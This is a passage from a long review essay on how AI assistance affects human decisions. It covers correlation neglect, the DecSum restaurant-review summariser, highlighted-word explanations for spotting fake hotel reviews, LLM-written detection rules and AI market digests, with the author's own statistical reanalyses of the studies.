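Someone who treats the average as five new cues does worse. Amin and colleagues show that this person's error is 1/T + 2λτ/T², where τ is the precision of the AI's information and T is the total precision the person believes they have. Here τ is 0.5 and T is 2.5, so the error is 0.528, which is higher than without help. If all five cues had been new, the error would have been 0.400.

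Amin and colleagues also prove that the effect of the AI's help equals the marginal value of its information (what an ideal person could gain from it) minus a penalty for misusing it. In the example, the marginal value is about 0.007 and the penalty about 0.035. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal person can never lose from extra information, but the theorem doesn't cover someone who misunderstands how the pieces of information relate.

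In this model, help always reduces the error if less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's. Above one half, help increases the error unless it is strong enough to make up for the double-counting. If someone has just read a text in full, a selection from it overlaps completely, and counting it as new evidence always makes their estimate worse. But Amin and colleagues assume that the person otherwise uses their own cues perfectly, which rules out the benefit in the ten-cue example. A real reader might gain from better focus and lose from double-counting at the same time. Showing the selection instead of the full text avoids this overlap, although the reader may still double-count two selected sentences that describe the same event.

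*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to choices between two answers and adds a second habit, giving the AI's information too little weight. This can partly offset the first habit, ignoring overlap. When people ignore overlap, help can do harm once the overlap exceeds 50% if they give the AI's information full weight, or 75% if they give it half weight.

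Kong and colleagues tested this on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The workers' larger error was giving the AI's information little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved.

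Double-counting therefore did little harm in ChatBench. But the low overlap may be specific to that setting, because the models drew on their own knowledge of the subject. A model that picks sentences from a document the person has already read is much more likely to repeat what the person knows.

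## A controlled experiment: model-chosen sentences and future restaurant ratings

Hsu and Tan built a system called DecSum to choose the sentences for their restaurant experiment. They hoped that if the sentences were enough for a trained model to predict a restaurant's rating, they would also be enough for a person.

The model is a version of Longformer, a 2020 language model that can process long documents. Hsu and Tan took 18,112 restaurants from Yelp's public data and used 64% to train the model, 16% to adjust its settings, and 20% to test it. The model learned to use the text of a restaurant's first ten reviews to predict its average rating after fifty.

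DecSum also needs a prediction for each sentence on its own. A model trained on ten reviews at a time may predict poorly from a single sentence. Two simpler models that Hsu and Tan tried predicted more than five stars for some sentences, and one predicted more than fifteen. Longformer's predictions were more sensible, with low ratings for complaints and high ratings for praise.

### What DecSum looks for

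DecSum gives every possible selection a score called a loss, which is lower for better selections. The loss has three terms, for match, spread and repetition. In the formulas below, X is the full text of the ten reviews, S is the selected sentences, and f is the model's predicted rating.

The match term compares the prediction from the selection with the prediction from the full text:

match = log |f(S) − f(X)|

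If the model predicts 3.9 stars from the full text and 3.8 from the selection, the difference is 0.1. Hsu and Tan call a close match between these predictions "decision faithfulness". The loss uses the logarithm of the difference, so every tenfold reduction in the difference lowers the loss by the same amount. DecSum therefore keeps improving the match even when the difference is already too small to matter to diners.

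The spread term uses the model's predictions for individual sentences. If P(S) is the set of predictions for the selected sentences and P(X) the set for all sentences, then:

spread = log W(P(S), P(X))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount, in stars, by which you would have to move the predictions in one set to match those in the other. Formally, it is the minimum of ∫ |a − b| dπ(a, b) over all ways π of pairing the two sets.

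For example, suppose the model predicts one star for a third of the sentences about a restaurant, three stars for another third and five stars for the rest. A selection of only five-star sentences is 2 stars away from the full set. A single three-star sentence is 1.33 stars away, and a one-star sentence together with a five-star sentence is only 0.67 away. The three-star sentence might match the overall prediction as well as the pair does, but a reader who saw only that sentence wouldn't learn that customers disagreed.

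The repetition term discourages sentences that resemble each other:

repetition = sum over x in S of the highest cos(x, y) for any other sentence y in S

Here, cos is the cosine similarity between the numerical representations that another language model produces for two sentences. It is close to 1 when the sentences mean nearly the same thing. DecSum finds the most similar other sentence in the selection for each selected sentence, then adds up these similarities.

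The total loss is α × match + β × spread + γ × repetition. In the main version, all three weights are 1. Setting a weight to 0 removes its term, which shows how much that term contributes.

### How the search works

DecSum can't try every combination of sentences. If the ten reviews contained 100 sentences, there would be about 75 million ways to choose five. Instead, DecSum uses a greedy search, which builds the summary one sentence at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining sentence and adds the one that gives the lowest total loss. Choosing five sentences this way would take 490 trials.

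A greedy search can never take back an early choice. Hsu and Tan therefore used a beam search, which keeps the four best partial summaries at each step and tries to extend all of them. A sentence that looked second-best at the start can still end up in the final summary. This takes about 1,700 trials in the example.

The first step uses only the spread term. If it also used the match term, the search could begin with whichever sentence best matches the overall prediction, such as a lukewarm remark that gets 3.9 stars when the full text does too. The match term would then be so low that almost any second sentence would make the total worse, and the search would stall.

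Only the spread term counts in the first step. The best first sentence is therefore one with the median predicted rating, because the median has the smallest average distance to the other ratings. All three terms count from the second step onwards. The median rating can be close to the overall prediction, so starting with it doesn't guarantee a varied summary.

The search continued until it had 15 sentences, and Hsu and Tan then cut the list off at the sentence that took it past 50 tokens. Processing the 3,623 test restaurants took three days, mostly because the match term requires a new prediction for every combination the search tries. Without that term, processing took less than an hour.

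### How well the model did with the summaries

The model's predictions were almost as accurate from DecSum's summaries as from all ten reviews. The mean squared error was 0.136 with the summaries and 0.135 with the full reviews, or a typical miss of about 0.37 stars in both cases. With random sentences of the same total length, the error was 0.475, or a typical miss of about 0.69 stars.

This is weaker evidence for the summaries than it looks, because Hsu and Tan scored the sentences with the same model DecSum had used to choose them. DecSum picked sentences from which the model would predict the same rating, and among millions of combinations, one will usually give the right number, whether or not a person could see why. The version without the spread term did slightly better on this measure, with an error of 0.135.

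The version without the match term is a fairer test, because its sentences weren't chosen to match the overall prediction. Its error was 0.283, much higher than the full system's but well below the error with random sentences. So selecting a representative range of sentences, as DecSum does, seems to preserve useful information, at least for the model.

Another result suggests that some of the match depends on details that most people would ignore, such as the order of three sentences. DecSum puts the selected sentences in the order in which they appear in the reviews. When Hsu and Tan instead kept them in the order DecSum had selected them, the model's accuracy on the 200 restaurant pairs from the human experiment fell from 85.5% to 75.0%.

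Hsu and Tan also checked the tone of the summaries with a separate model that classifies sentences as negative, neutral or positive. DecSum's sentences varied most in tone. Two standard summarisers, PreSumm and BART, favoured positive sentences, which could make a mediocre restaurant look good.

DecSum's summaries were less repetitive than the others but scored lower for grammar and coherence on an automatic measure of writing quality. Its summary for a branch of the sandwich chain Jimmy John's thanks the restaurant twice, then ends with "the kids" laughing at a man behind his back as he walks away. The summary doesn't explain who "the kids" are, though one of the randomly chosen sentences about the same branch suggests they are the staff.

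### The test with people

In the test data, 1,028 pairs of restaurants met Hsu and Tan's conditions. They drew 200 of these pairs at random, with no more than 25 from any one city. They then recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only workers who had finished at least 50 jobs and had an acceptance rate of at least 99%.

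Each worker saw an example, judged ten pairs and answered a short survey. The task took about ten minutes and paid about $10 an hour. Workers had to spend at least 20 seconds on each pair, which some found too long. Nobody could take part twice.

Hsu and Tan tested four kinds of summary, each about 50 tokens long: DecSum's summaries, random sentences, and sentences chosen using PreSumm or integrated gradients. PreSumm picks sentences without using the rating model. Integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributed to a model's prediction, and Hsu and Tan showed the sentences with the highest totals. Three people judged each pair with each kind of summary, giving 600 guesses per kind, from about 60 people.

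The table compares people's accuracy with the model's accuracy on the same 200 pairs.

| What the reader saw | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 85.5% | not tested |
| DecSum | 85.5% | 54.7% |
| PreSumm | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Random sentences | 58.0% | 50.7% |

The model did better than people with every kind of summary. Even with random sentences, it was right on 58.0% of the pairs, while people got almost no information from the same sentences. So 50 tokens of randomly chosen sentences contain some usable information about the rating.

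The 200 pairs were unusually easy for the model. With the full text, it was right on 76.0% of all 1,028 eligible pairs, 9.5 points lower than on the 200. Random sampling alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The limit of 25 pairs per city may have changed the mix. The gap between people and the model might be smaller on a more typical set of pairs.

### Two pairs of restaurants

Hsu and Tan illustrate the difference between the summaries with two restaurants in Tempe, Arizona: a branch of the pancake chain IHOP and a Persian restaurant called Tasty Kabob. Tasty Kabob had the higher rating after fifty reviews.

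PreSumm's summary for IHOP is entirely positive. It mentions delicious pancakes, great service, a clean room and the chance to watch football over breakfast. Its summary for Tasty Kabob mentions an ice cream with a secret flavour and describes the restaurant as among the best of its kind in Arizona but not as good as some in California. One of the three people who read these summaries chose correctly.

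DecSum's summary for IHOP also mentions the football and the pancakes, but between them a customer reports that the soup arrived cold, the server forgot the drinks, and the soup came back from the microwave overcooked. For Tasty Kabob, DecSum chose two favourable sentences and one from a customer who kept eating a dish only to pass the time until lunch came. All three readers chose Tasty Kabob.

The sentence about cold soup shows the purpose of the spread term. The model predicted a low rating from that sentence, so including it brought the summary closer to the full range of opinions about IHOP.

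But three correct answers out of three are weak evidence, because coin tosses would produce that on one pair in eight. If everybody had guessed at random on all 200 pairs, about 12 pairs would have favoured DecSum at least this much, with three right answers from its summaries and at most one from PreSumm's.

Another example in the paper looks much less promising. In Las Vegas, Village Pub & Poker ended up with a higher rating than Cafe Pan. In DecSum's summary for the pub, one customer complains that it has no outside seating on the lake, and another found the food okay but wouldn't return unless their parents paid. The sentences for Cafe Pan are mostly neutral, such as a comment that there is plenty of seating and a reviewer's plan to update the review after trying something else.

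A person who goes by tone would probably pick Cafe Pan, the wrong answer. This is a guess, since Hsu and Tan don't report how people did on this pair, but nothing in these sentences seems to point to the right answer.

### Did DecSum beat chance?

Hsu and Tan conclude that DecSum is the only method that enabled people to do better than chance. DecSum's score of 54.7% is significantly different from 50% (p = 0.017), while the other three scores are not. But this doesn't establish that DecSum's summaries are better than the others. One score can differ significantly from 50% when another doesn't, even if the difference between the two scores is small enough to be luck.

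The calculations in the rest of this subsection do not come from the paper. Unless stated otherwise, they treat the 600 guesses for each kind of summary as independent.

The most relevant comparison is with random sentences, because it shows what DecSum's selection adds. DecSum leads by 4 points, or 24 more right answers in 600. The standard error of this difference is about 2.9 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 9.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement, no improvement, or slight harm.

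Hsu and Tan don't name the test behind their p-value of 0.017, and a simple coin-toss calculation for 328 right answers out of 600 gives about 0.025. More importantly, they tested four kinds of summary. If all four were useless, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.017 or lower would be about 7%. The usual correction for four tests raises the p-value to about 0.07, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

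This correction is arguably too strict. Hsu and Tan designed DecSum and included the other three methods for comparison. If they had planned from the start to test only DecSum against 50%, no correction would be necessary. This argument reasonably supports the claim that people did better than guessing with DecSum, but it doesn't help with the comparison to random sentences.

DecSum looks somewhat better against all three alternatives combined, which scored 49.7%. Its lead is 5 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. This comparison uses more data, but it mixes random sentences with two methods that may have misled people. PreSumm, for example, tends to select praise. A lead over misleading summaries is weaker evidence that DecSum helps than a lead over random sentences would be.

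The guesses are also unlikely to be fully independent, since each person made ten of them and three people read the same summaries for each pair. If the correlation between right answers on the same pair were 0.2, the 600 guesses would give about as much information as 430 independent ones. The simple p-value against 50% would then rise from 0.025 to about 0.05, even without a correction for four tests.

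On the other hand, the groups judged the same 200 pairs. If some pairs were hard with any kind of summary, comparing the groups pair by pair would be more precise than the calculation above. That would require the individual guesses, but the instructions Hsu and Tan published with their code explain how to reproduce the summaries and don't mention any data from the human test.

Hsu and Tan also point out that three people got 90% right with DecSum, while nobody did with the other summaries. If all 240 or so participants had guessed by tossing coins, we would expect two or three of them to get at least nine out of ten right. The total number of high scorers is therefore consistent with luck, although luck would put all three in the DecSum group only one time in 64.

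With DecSum, 31 people scored at least 60%, compared with 27 with random sentences and about 23 expected from guessing. This is the same small advantage measured in another way, so it adds little independent evidence.

The estimated share of the gap closed is about 11%, but given the uncertainty in the 4-point lead, it could be anywhere from about −5% to 28%. Even 28% would leave most of the gap, so DecSum fairly clearly didn't bring people close to the model. It isn't clear whether it helped at all, and estimating such a small difference precisely would take far more than 600 guesses per group.

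### Why the sentences helped people so little

With DecSum's summaries, the model was about 31 points more accurate than people. This could mean that the sentences contain good evidence that people can't interpret, or that the sentences match the model's prediction for reasons that have little to do with evidence, as the effect of sentence order suggests.

Testing a different model on DecSum's sentences could help distinguish these explanations. If a model that had no part in selecting them also did well, the sentences would have to contain information that doesn't depend on Longformer's quirks, and people might learn to use it, perhaps with some training. If that model did no better than people, the problem would be the selection. Hsu and Tan used a separate model to classify the tone of the sentences, but not to choose between restaurants, so it doesn't settle this.

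The low human score makes it less of a worry that DecSum's sentences gave away the model's answer, because it suggests that few people noticed if they did. If people's choices matched the model's equally often whether it was right or wrong, an accuracy of 54.7% would mean that they matched on only about 57% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The workers' descriptions of how they decided suggest that many used simple rules. One person compared the tone of the two summaries and picked the more positive one. Another looked for problems that seemed to be ongoing and ignored those that seemed to be one-offs. The second rule is sensible, but 50 tokens rarely show how often something happened. The customer with the cold soup could have been the only one out of ten to get it, or one of several.

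Some workers also used information outside the summaries. One looked at the restaurants' names and locations when the summaries weren't enough. Names can help, since many Americans already have an opinion of IHOP, for example. But workers saw the names with all four kinds of summary, so names can't explain why one kind did better than another.

The reviews may also contain evidence that no selection of sentences would show. In *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters*, Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024) used Yelp data to compare reviewers who tend to give unusually high or unusually low ratings. The harsh reviewers were better at predicting which restaurants would later reach at least 4.5 stars. Two restaurants with the same early average can therefore have different prospects if one had harsher reviewers. DecSum selects sentences only by their text, so it can't take a reviewer's habits into account.

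### What people thought of the summaries

In the survey after the task, 16 workers who had seen the integrated-gradients summaries strongly agreed that these had helped them decide which restaurant would have the higher rating, compared with 12 who had seen DecSum's summaries. Yet the integrated-gradients group had the lowest accuracy of any group, at 48.8%, and the DecSum group had the highest.

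The order was reversed when people were asked whether the summaries had helped them assess their confidence. In the DecSum group, 15 people strongly agreed, compared with 10 in the integrated-gradients group.

With about 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences this large, so we can't conclude that people prefer worse summaries. There is also no evidence in the ratings that people could tell which summaries worked. Hsu and Tan report that the ratings generally did not correlate with actual performance.

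The groups' accuracy differed by at most 6 points, which is probably too little for anyone to notice over ten pairs. The answers are hard to infer from the reviews, so workers also had little to learn from in the main task. One worker, who had got the practice question wrong, "basically felt like" they were guessing but still called the task interesting and engaging.

### Comparisons the experiment left out

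Because people in the pilot studies had trouble with the full text, Hsu and Tan didn't include a group that read all ten reviews. That is a good practical reason, and it may even mean that a short selection would have done better. But without such a group, the experiment can't show whether a selection helps people more than reading everything.

Random sentences are easier to beat than the full text because, at about 50 tokens per restaurant, they leave out roughly 97% of what the reviewers wrote. Hsu and Tan also tested other lengths with the model. Above 100 tokens, random sentences preserved its original prediction better than most other alternatives to DecSum, probably because a larger random sample represents the reviews more fairly. People might have done better with 200 random tokens than with 50 chosen ones, and a diner could read either in about a minute.

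The experiment also had no group that saw the model's answer. Anyone who always copied it would have been right on 85.5% of the pairs. Even someone who followed the model on a random three quarters of the pairs, and picked the other restaurant on the rest, would have scored about 68%. If the only goal is to pick the better restaurant, there is a strong case for showing the answer, although it assumes that people would follow it that often.

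Finally, nobody judged the pairs from the names and locations alone. The random-sentence group's 50.7% accuracy reflects how people did with poor evidence, which isn't quite the same as unaided accuracy. If random sentences distracted people from useful knowledge about the restaurants, some of DecSum's lead might come from distracting them less.

### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the human test, or a rerun in which a current language model chooses the sentences. The evidence for DecSum's effect on people is therefore a single experiment with a model from 2020. Newer models might choose better sentences or explain what the sentences mean, but a new experiment would be needed to show whether this makes people more accurate.

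*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) develops the underlying idea differently, by training a language model to write short summaries of what a person has watched, bought or visited. A second model then tries to pick the person's next activity from four options, using only the summary. The first model gets a reward if the pick is right and a smaller one for keeping the summary short.

DecSum is designed to reproduce a model's prediction, including its mistakes, while this method rewards summaries that lead to the right answer. The summaries were about 74% shorter than the full histories, and the second model's predictions were on average 12.4% better with them. As with the ten cues, the reader did better with less text, but here the reader was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model with no special training for the task. A version that Wu and colleagues trained to predict the next activity reached 94%,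 so the full histories contained much more information than the untrained model could use.

Recent work on finance shows that a good language model doesn't automatically keep what matters for a decision when it summarizes. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini to condense quarterly reports and earnings calls from large American companies to about 4–5% of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was bad, neutral or good. Because different models wrote and read the summaries, the study avoids much of the circularity in DecSum's machine results.

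The summaries changed the judgement for 31.5% of the quarterly reports and 24.9% of the earnings calls. The models don't always give the same answer twice, but rereading the original changed the judgement for only 7.0% and 5.7%, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to missing context, such as caveats, comparisons and bad news that offsets good news. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts.

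Telling GPT-5.4-mini to keep such context also helped. For the quarterly reports, the share of changed judgements fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length. For the earnings calls, it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be due to chance. These calls are shorter, so the ordinary summaries already kept most of their context.

DecSum's spread term serves a similar purpose, since it lets a summary full of praise also include the cold soup. But Lee and colleagues mainly measured whether a summary preserved a model's judgement, which it can do even when that judgement is wrong, and they did not test people. Others have since measured the decisions people make after reading. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) does this for market commentaries and cites DecSum as a forerunner.

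## Controlled experiments: highlighted words and shown answers in spotting fake reviews

The restaurant experiment had no group that saw the model's answer, so it can't show whether selected evidence helps people more or less than the answer itself. Lai and Tan had already tested both explanations and answers as aids for spotting fake hotel reviews.

### From a bare review to a confident answer

Lai and Tan used 1,600 hotel reviews, including both praise and complaints. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half were fake. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the reviews and kept the other 320 for the test. The classifier gives each word a weight, whose sign depends on whether the word suggests a genuine or a fake review. It adds up the weights of the words in a review, ignoring their order, and the sign of the total determines its answer. It was right on 87% of the test reviews.

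The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, with a separate group of 80 for each kind of help. Each worker saw three practice reviews with the right answers and then judged 20 test reviews. Each group judged every test review five times in total. Workers earned 5 cents per review and a 2-cent bonus for each right answer.

One group saw only the reviews. Three other groups also saw an explanation, but not the model's answer. The first saw the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in a single colour, the second saw the same words in shades of blue, darker for larger weights, and the third saw the two most similar training reviews. Other groups saw the model's answer, either alone, with one of the explanations, or with a statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

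| What people saw with the review | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – |
| The answer | 61.9% | 30% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 52% |
| The answer and shaded words | 72.5% | 60% |
| The answer and its stated accuracy | 74.6% | 65% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% | 100% |

Explanations without an answer helped only slightly. Both kinds of highlighting raised accuracy significantly above 51.1%, but the similar reviews did not. The shaded words did best of the three, though their lead could be due to chance. People who saw them were still significantly less accurate than people who saw only the answer, so the shaded words closed less than 30% of the gap.

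Even this small gain may be largely due to the three practice reviews. One was a fake with the word "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in the test. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice reviews, because participants got no other explanation of what a highlighted word meant.

The shown answer helped more, but people would have done better by copying it every time, which would have scored 87%. Even those who knew how accurate the model was scored only 74.6%. That group was also the fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes, while people who compared similar reviews without an answer averaged 14.4 minutes.

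Adding highlighted words to the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points. The highlights may have helped people judge when the model was right, but they may also have made people more willing to accept whatever it predicted.

### Highlights on random words

To separate these possibilities, Lai and Tan showed another group the model's answer and highlighted the same number of words in each review, but chose the words at random. These highlights carry no information about how the model reached its answer, so they work like a placebo in a drug trial.

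People's decisions matched the model's answer on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights, the placebo, and 78.7% with real ones. Both figures were significantly higher than with the answer alone. Guo and colleagues later used this experiment's data to estimate how much each addition improved accuracy over the answer alone. The gain was 10 points for real highlights (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), 8 points for similar reviews (4 to 11) and 7 points for random highlights (3 to 10). Random highlights therefore produced about 70% of the gain from real ones.

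Lai and Tan take the remaining difference as a sign that people got something valuable out of the real highlights. But a simple calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that how often people followed the model explains nearly all of their accuracy. Someone who followed the model on 78.7% of reviews, with no idea when it was wrong, would be right 71.2% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). The group with real highlights scored 72.5%, so knowing when to disagree with the model added only about 1.3 points.

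The group followed about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, by our calculation from these figures. This is a small difference for people who were supposed to be checking the model's reasoning.

The same arithmetic can explain why real highlights beat random ones. Following the model on an extra 5.3% of reviews should raise accuracy by about 3.9 points, even if people choose those reviews blindly. Guo and colleagues' estimates for the two kinds of highlights differ by 3 points. Real highlights may simply have been more persuasive, perhaps because they fell on words that looked relevant.

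In all five groups for which Lai and Tan made the comparison, people followed the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. But the difference was statistically significant only in the group that saw the stated accuracy and the group with random highlights, neither of which saw real highlights. This is not strong evidence that real highlights fail to reveal errors, because each group made only about 208 judgements on reviews that the model got wrong.

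Much of the gain in this experiment therefore came from people following a good model more often, and little came from reading the evidence better. People were still more accurate, which may be enough for someone who only wants to remove fake reviews. But highlights from a model that was wrong most of the time would probably have made people less accurate.

Lai and Tan also tested how people respond to false claims about accuracy. They told some groups that the same model was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. An accuracy of 50% would make the model's answers worthless. Yet people who saw that figure relied on the model more, and were significantly more accurate, than people who saw its answers with no accuracy figure.

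They benefited only because the figure was false. If the model had really been guessing, relying on it more would have gained them nothing.

The wording mattered too. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", accuracy was about 7% lower and reliance about 10% lower than with the percentage alone. With this explanation, neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly from that of the group that saw no figure. Many people apparently took the number itself as a recommendation until they were told what it meant.

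### What the highlights lacked

The highlighted words contained useful evidence. Guo and colleagues estimate that an ideal reader who saw only the highlighted words or the similar reviews could capture roughly 40–50% of the gain available from the full text. They recreated the explanations from Lai and Tan's description because the published data did not include the ones participants saw.

But Lai and Tan's participants, unlike an ideal reader, mostly did not know which words suggest a fake. Lai and colleagues tried to supply this information in two ways, by showing whether each word suggested a fake or a genuine review and by teaching people the pattern before they started. They ran three experiments, each with 480 workers, using the same collection of reviews and hypotheses registered in advance.

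### Teaching the pattern

In the first experiment, people received training but no help during the test. One group spent at least 30 seconds reading a short list of guidelines that Lai and colleagues had taken from scientific papers on the language of fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and use more superlatives, while genuine reviews contain more detail about the physical space, such as the size of the bathroom.

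Three groups learned from ten example reviews instead. They guessed whether each one was fake, then saw the right answer and the model's prediction, with important words in red if they suggested a fake and green if they suggested a genuine review. A fifth group received both guidelines and examples, and a control group had no training.

All five trained groups scored around 60%, better than the control group, but only the gains from the guidelines (p = 0.018) and from ten randomly chosen examples (p = 0.007) were statistically significant. These p-values correspond to gains of roughly 6 points, assuming that individual scores varied about as much as chance would make them vary over 20 reviews. That estimate is not from the paper. The classifier scored 86.3%, so most of the gap between it and the participants remained.

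These people beat the untrained group without seeing the model's answer or any other help on the reviews they judged, so they can't have been copying and must have learned something. Their gain is small, but it is better evidence of improved judgement than the much larger gains from the shown answer.

Two groups saw examples chosen by an algorithm, and neither did significantly better than the group with random examples. For one group, the algorithm picked ten reviews that together covered as many of the model's important words as possible. For the other, it favoured important words that came up again after a gap, since research on education suggests that spaced repetition improves memory. The model still determined which words to colour in all three groups, so this comparison tests only the choice of reviews.

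Lai and colleagues had also watched 16 engineering graduate students do the task while thinking aloud. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered a couple of rules and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen algorithmically selected examples, seven relied on words they had memorised. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words suggested a review was genuine or deceptive, and made up reasons to help themselves remember.

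This may explain why training had a limited effect. The classifier applies thousands of small weights consistently, but a person can remember perhaps a handful of them after ten examples. A reason such as "people who never stayed there can't describe the bathroom" is easier to remember than a list of words, and it applies to words that were not in the examples.

### Colours that nearly give the answer

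In the second experiment, everyone first trained with the guidelines and the examples chosen for spaced repetition. The groups then got different amounts of help during the test. People who got no further help again scored about 60%. Even after this training, highlighting the important words in a single colour made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the model's answer, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy brought no significant further gain.

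Lai and colleagues see highlighting words as a way to improve people's accuracy while leaving them more control than showing them the answer does. People who saw only the highlighted words did about as well as people who also saw the answer, and they had to decide for themselves.

But the colours nearly reveal the answer, because a reader can count the words in each colour. In the example that Lai and colleagues print, seven words are red and three are green, and the review is indeed fake. We can't tell from the experiment how many people counted, so the extra 10 points are not clear evidence that they understood the reviews better.

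Some evidence suggests that the trained participants could tell when the model was wrong. When they saw its answers, they followed right ones significantly more often than wrong ones. In the groups with coloured words, 26 of 320 people (8.1%) did better than the model on the 20 reviews they each judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues find this encouraging.

People need very little skill to produce the second result, however. Someone who follows the model on 19 reviews and overrides it on one chosen at random will beat it whenever the model is wrong on that one, about 14% of the time. People could therefore beat the model more often either because they read better or because they copied nearly all of its answers.

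The third experiment compared highlights from two models. BERT, a neural network, scored 90.9% on the test reviews and the simple classifier scored 86.3%, but people did better with the simple classifier's highlights than with either of two kinds derived from BERT, whether or not they had training. One of the BERT versions lacked red and green, which put it at a disadvantage, but the other had both colors. Training improved accuracy significantly for all three kinds of highlight, to about 70% in the best case.

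The more accurate model therefore helped people less. A simple classifier's answer is a sum of word weights, so highlighting ten words represents it fairly well. BERT's answer also depends on how words combine, and highlighting a few words leaves out much of that.

### How far the lesson travels

People in these experiments practised and were tested on reviews of the same 20 hotels, so the patterns they learned were more likely to hold in the test. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" would mean something different in a review of a New York hotel, where a guest might mention it as a comparison. They hope that people who understand a pattern could notice such a change and adjust for it, but the experiments did not test this.

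The model's large lead may not hold for other kinds of deception either. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that programs that analyse language sometimes detect lies better than people do, but rarely by enough for researchers to give up on human judgement. Lai and Tan also warn against generalising from the classifier's high accuracy. For example, a dishonest reviewer could copy a genuine review word for word, and no analysis of the text could identify the copy as fake.

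### Rules written by language models

Language models can now produce guidelines automatically. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a language model write general rules for four tasks, including detecting deception and AI-written text. Chenhao Tan, who worked on the earlier experiments, co-wrote the paper.

Some of the rules come from research papers, which the model first summarises. Others come from labelled examples, through a process of trial and error:

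1. The model proposes rules that might explain a small set of examples.
2. For each new example, a model applies the most successful rules so far, and the program records which of them gave the right answer.
3. When enough examples have defeated several rules, the model studies these failures and writes new rules.
4. The program keeps the rules with the highest scores. A rule's score is its accuracy so far plus a bonus if it has had few trials, so that a promising new rule isn't discarded too early.

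In one version, the model also revises each new rule several times, alternating between the research summaries and the examples that the old rules got wrong. Another version combines rules from both sources and removes duplicates.

Drawing rules from both examples and papers is partly meant to guard against the "Chicago" problem. Rules that fit one set of examples closely may fail on another, while rules from the literature may be too general or lack support in the data. Liu and colleagues therefore asked language models to apply the rules to texts from other sources, across five datasets. The combined rules were 3.37% more accurate than rules from examples alone and 15.75% more accurate than rules from papers alone.

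They also tested whether the rules for two of the tasks helped people. Accuracy rose by 7.44% in detecting deception and 14.19% in detecting AI-written text, both statistically significant gains. If these figures are percentage points, the first is close to the gain of roughly 6 points from the 2020 tutorials, and the second is about twice as large.

Someone given a general rule, such as that genuine reviews include more concrete details, still has to decide whether a particular review fits it. If such rules were the only help people had, they can't have improved by copying a prediction, and this would be further evidence that a model can improve people's judgment without giving them the answer in each case.

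The rules may work better than highlights because they show whether each clue points to a fake or a genuine review, and often describe a pattern that people can recognise in words they haven't seen before. They also have an advantage over the earlier training if people can consult them while judging, since participants in the 2020 study complained that they couldn't look back at the guidelines.

The gain on AI-written text was larger, but it may not last as long as the gain on fake hotel reviews written by people. Rules for recognising AI-written text describe patterns in the output of particular models, and newer models may not produce the same patterns. People who invent a hotel stay will probably still know little about details such as the bathroom.

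## Experiments and field data: forecasting with AI-written digests and assistants

The hotel review experiments used short texts with known answers. Forecasters have much more to read, most of it irrelevant, and nobody can look up the answer until the event happens. A model can help them by condensing the news into a digest, or by discussing the question and suggesting a forecast.

### Three investors and thirty days of market news

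In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, researchers in Taiwan and Japan asked three investors to read market digests and make hypothetical trades in Taiwanese shares. The investors had two, four and seven years of experience and could not look anything up. They earned 130% of the minimum wage, plus $65 if they beat the language models doing the same task and up to $100 for ranking first among the three.

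The investors used a morning brief, which summarises the previous session and the overnight news, to pick shares that would rise or fall by the end of the day. They used a closing report to predict the next day's opening prices. The closing report includes interpretation of the day's trading and speculation about the next session, so it can come close to giving readers the answer.

Some digests were transcripts from financial news channels, and GPT-4o wrote the others. GPT-4o couldn't process all of the roughly 2,400 articles published each day, so the researchers gave it only news about either the most active shares, ranked by price swings, trading volume and institutional trading, or the companies the journalists had mentioned. GPT-4o therefore chose only what to say about those companies, and it used its own words, whereas DecSum copied whole sentences.

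The table gives the range of accuracy among the three people and among three language models that traded on the same digests.

| Digest | People, morning | Models, morning | People, closing | Models, closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 34–40% | 39–45% | 42–51% | 59–66% |
| GPT-4o, active shares | 43–49% | 43–47% | 49–75% | 54–57% |
| GPT-4o, journalists' companies | 40–49% | 42–48% | 53–57% | 55–60% |

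In 11 of the 12 comparisons between one of GPT-4o's digests and the journalists' text for the same person, the person did better with the digest.

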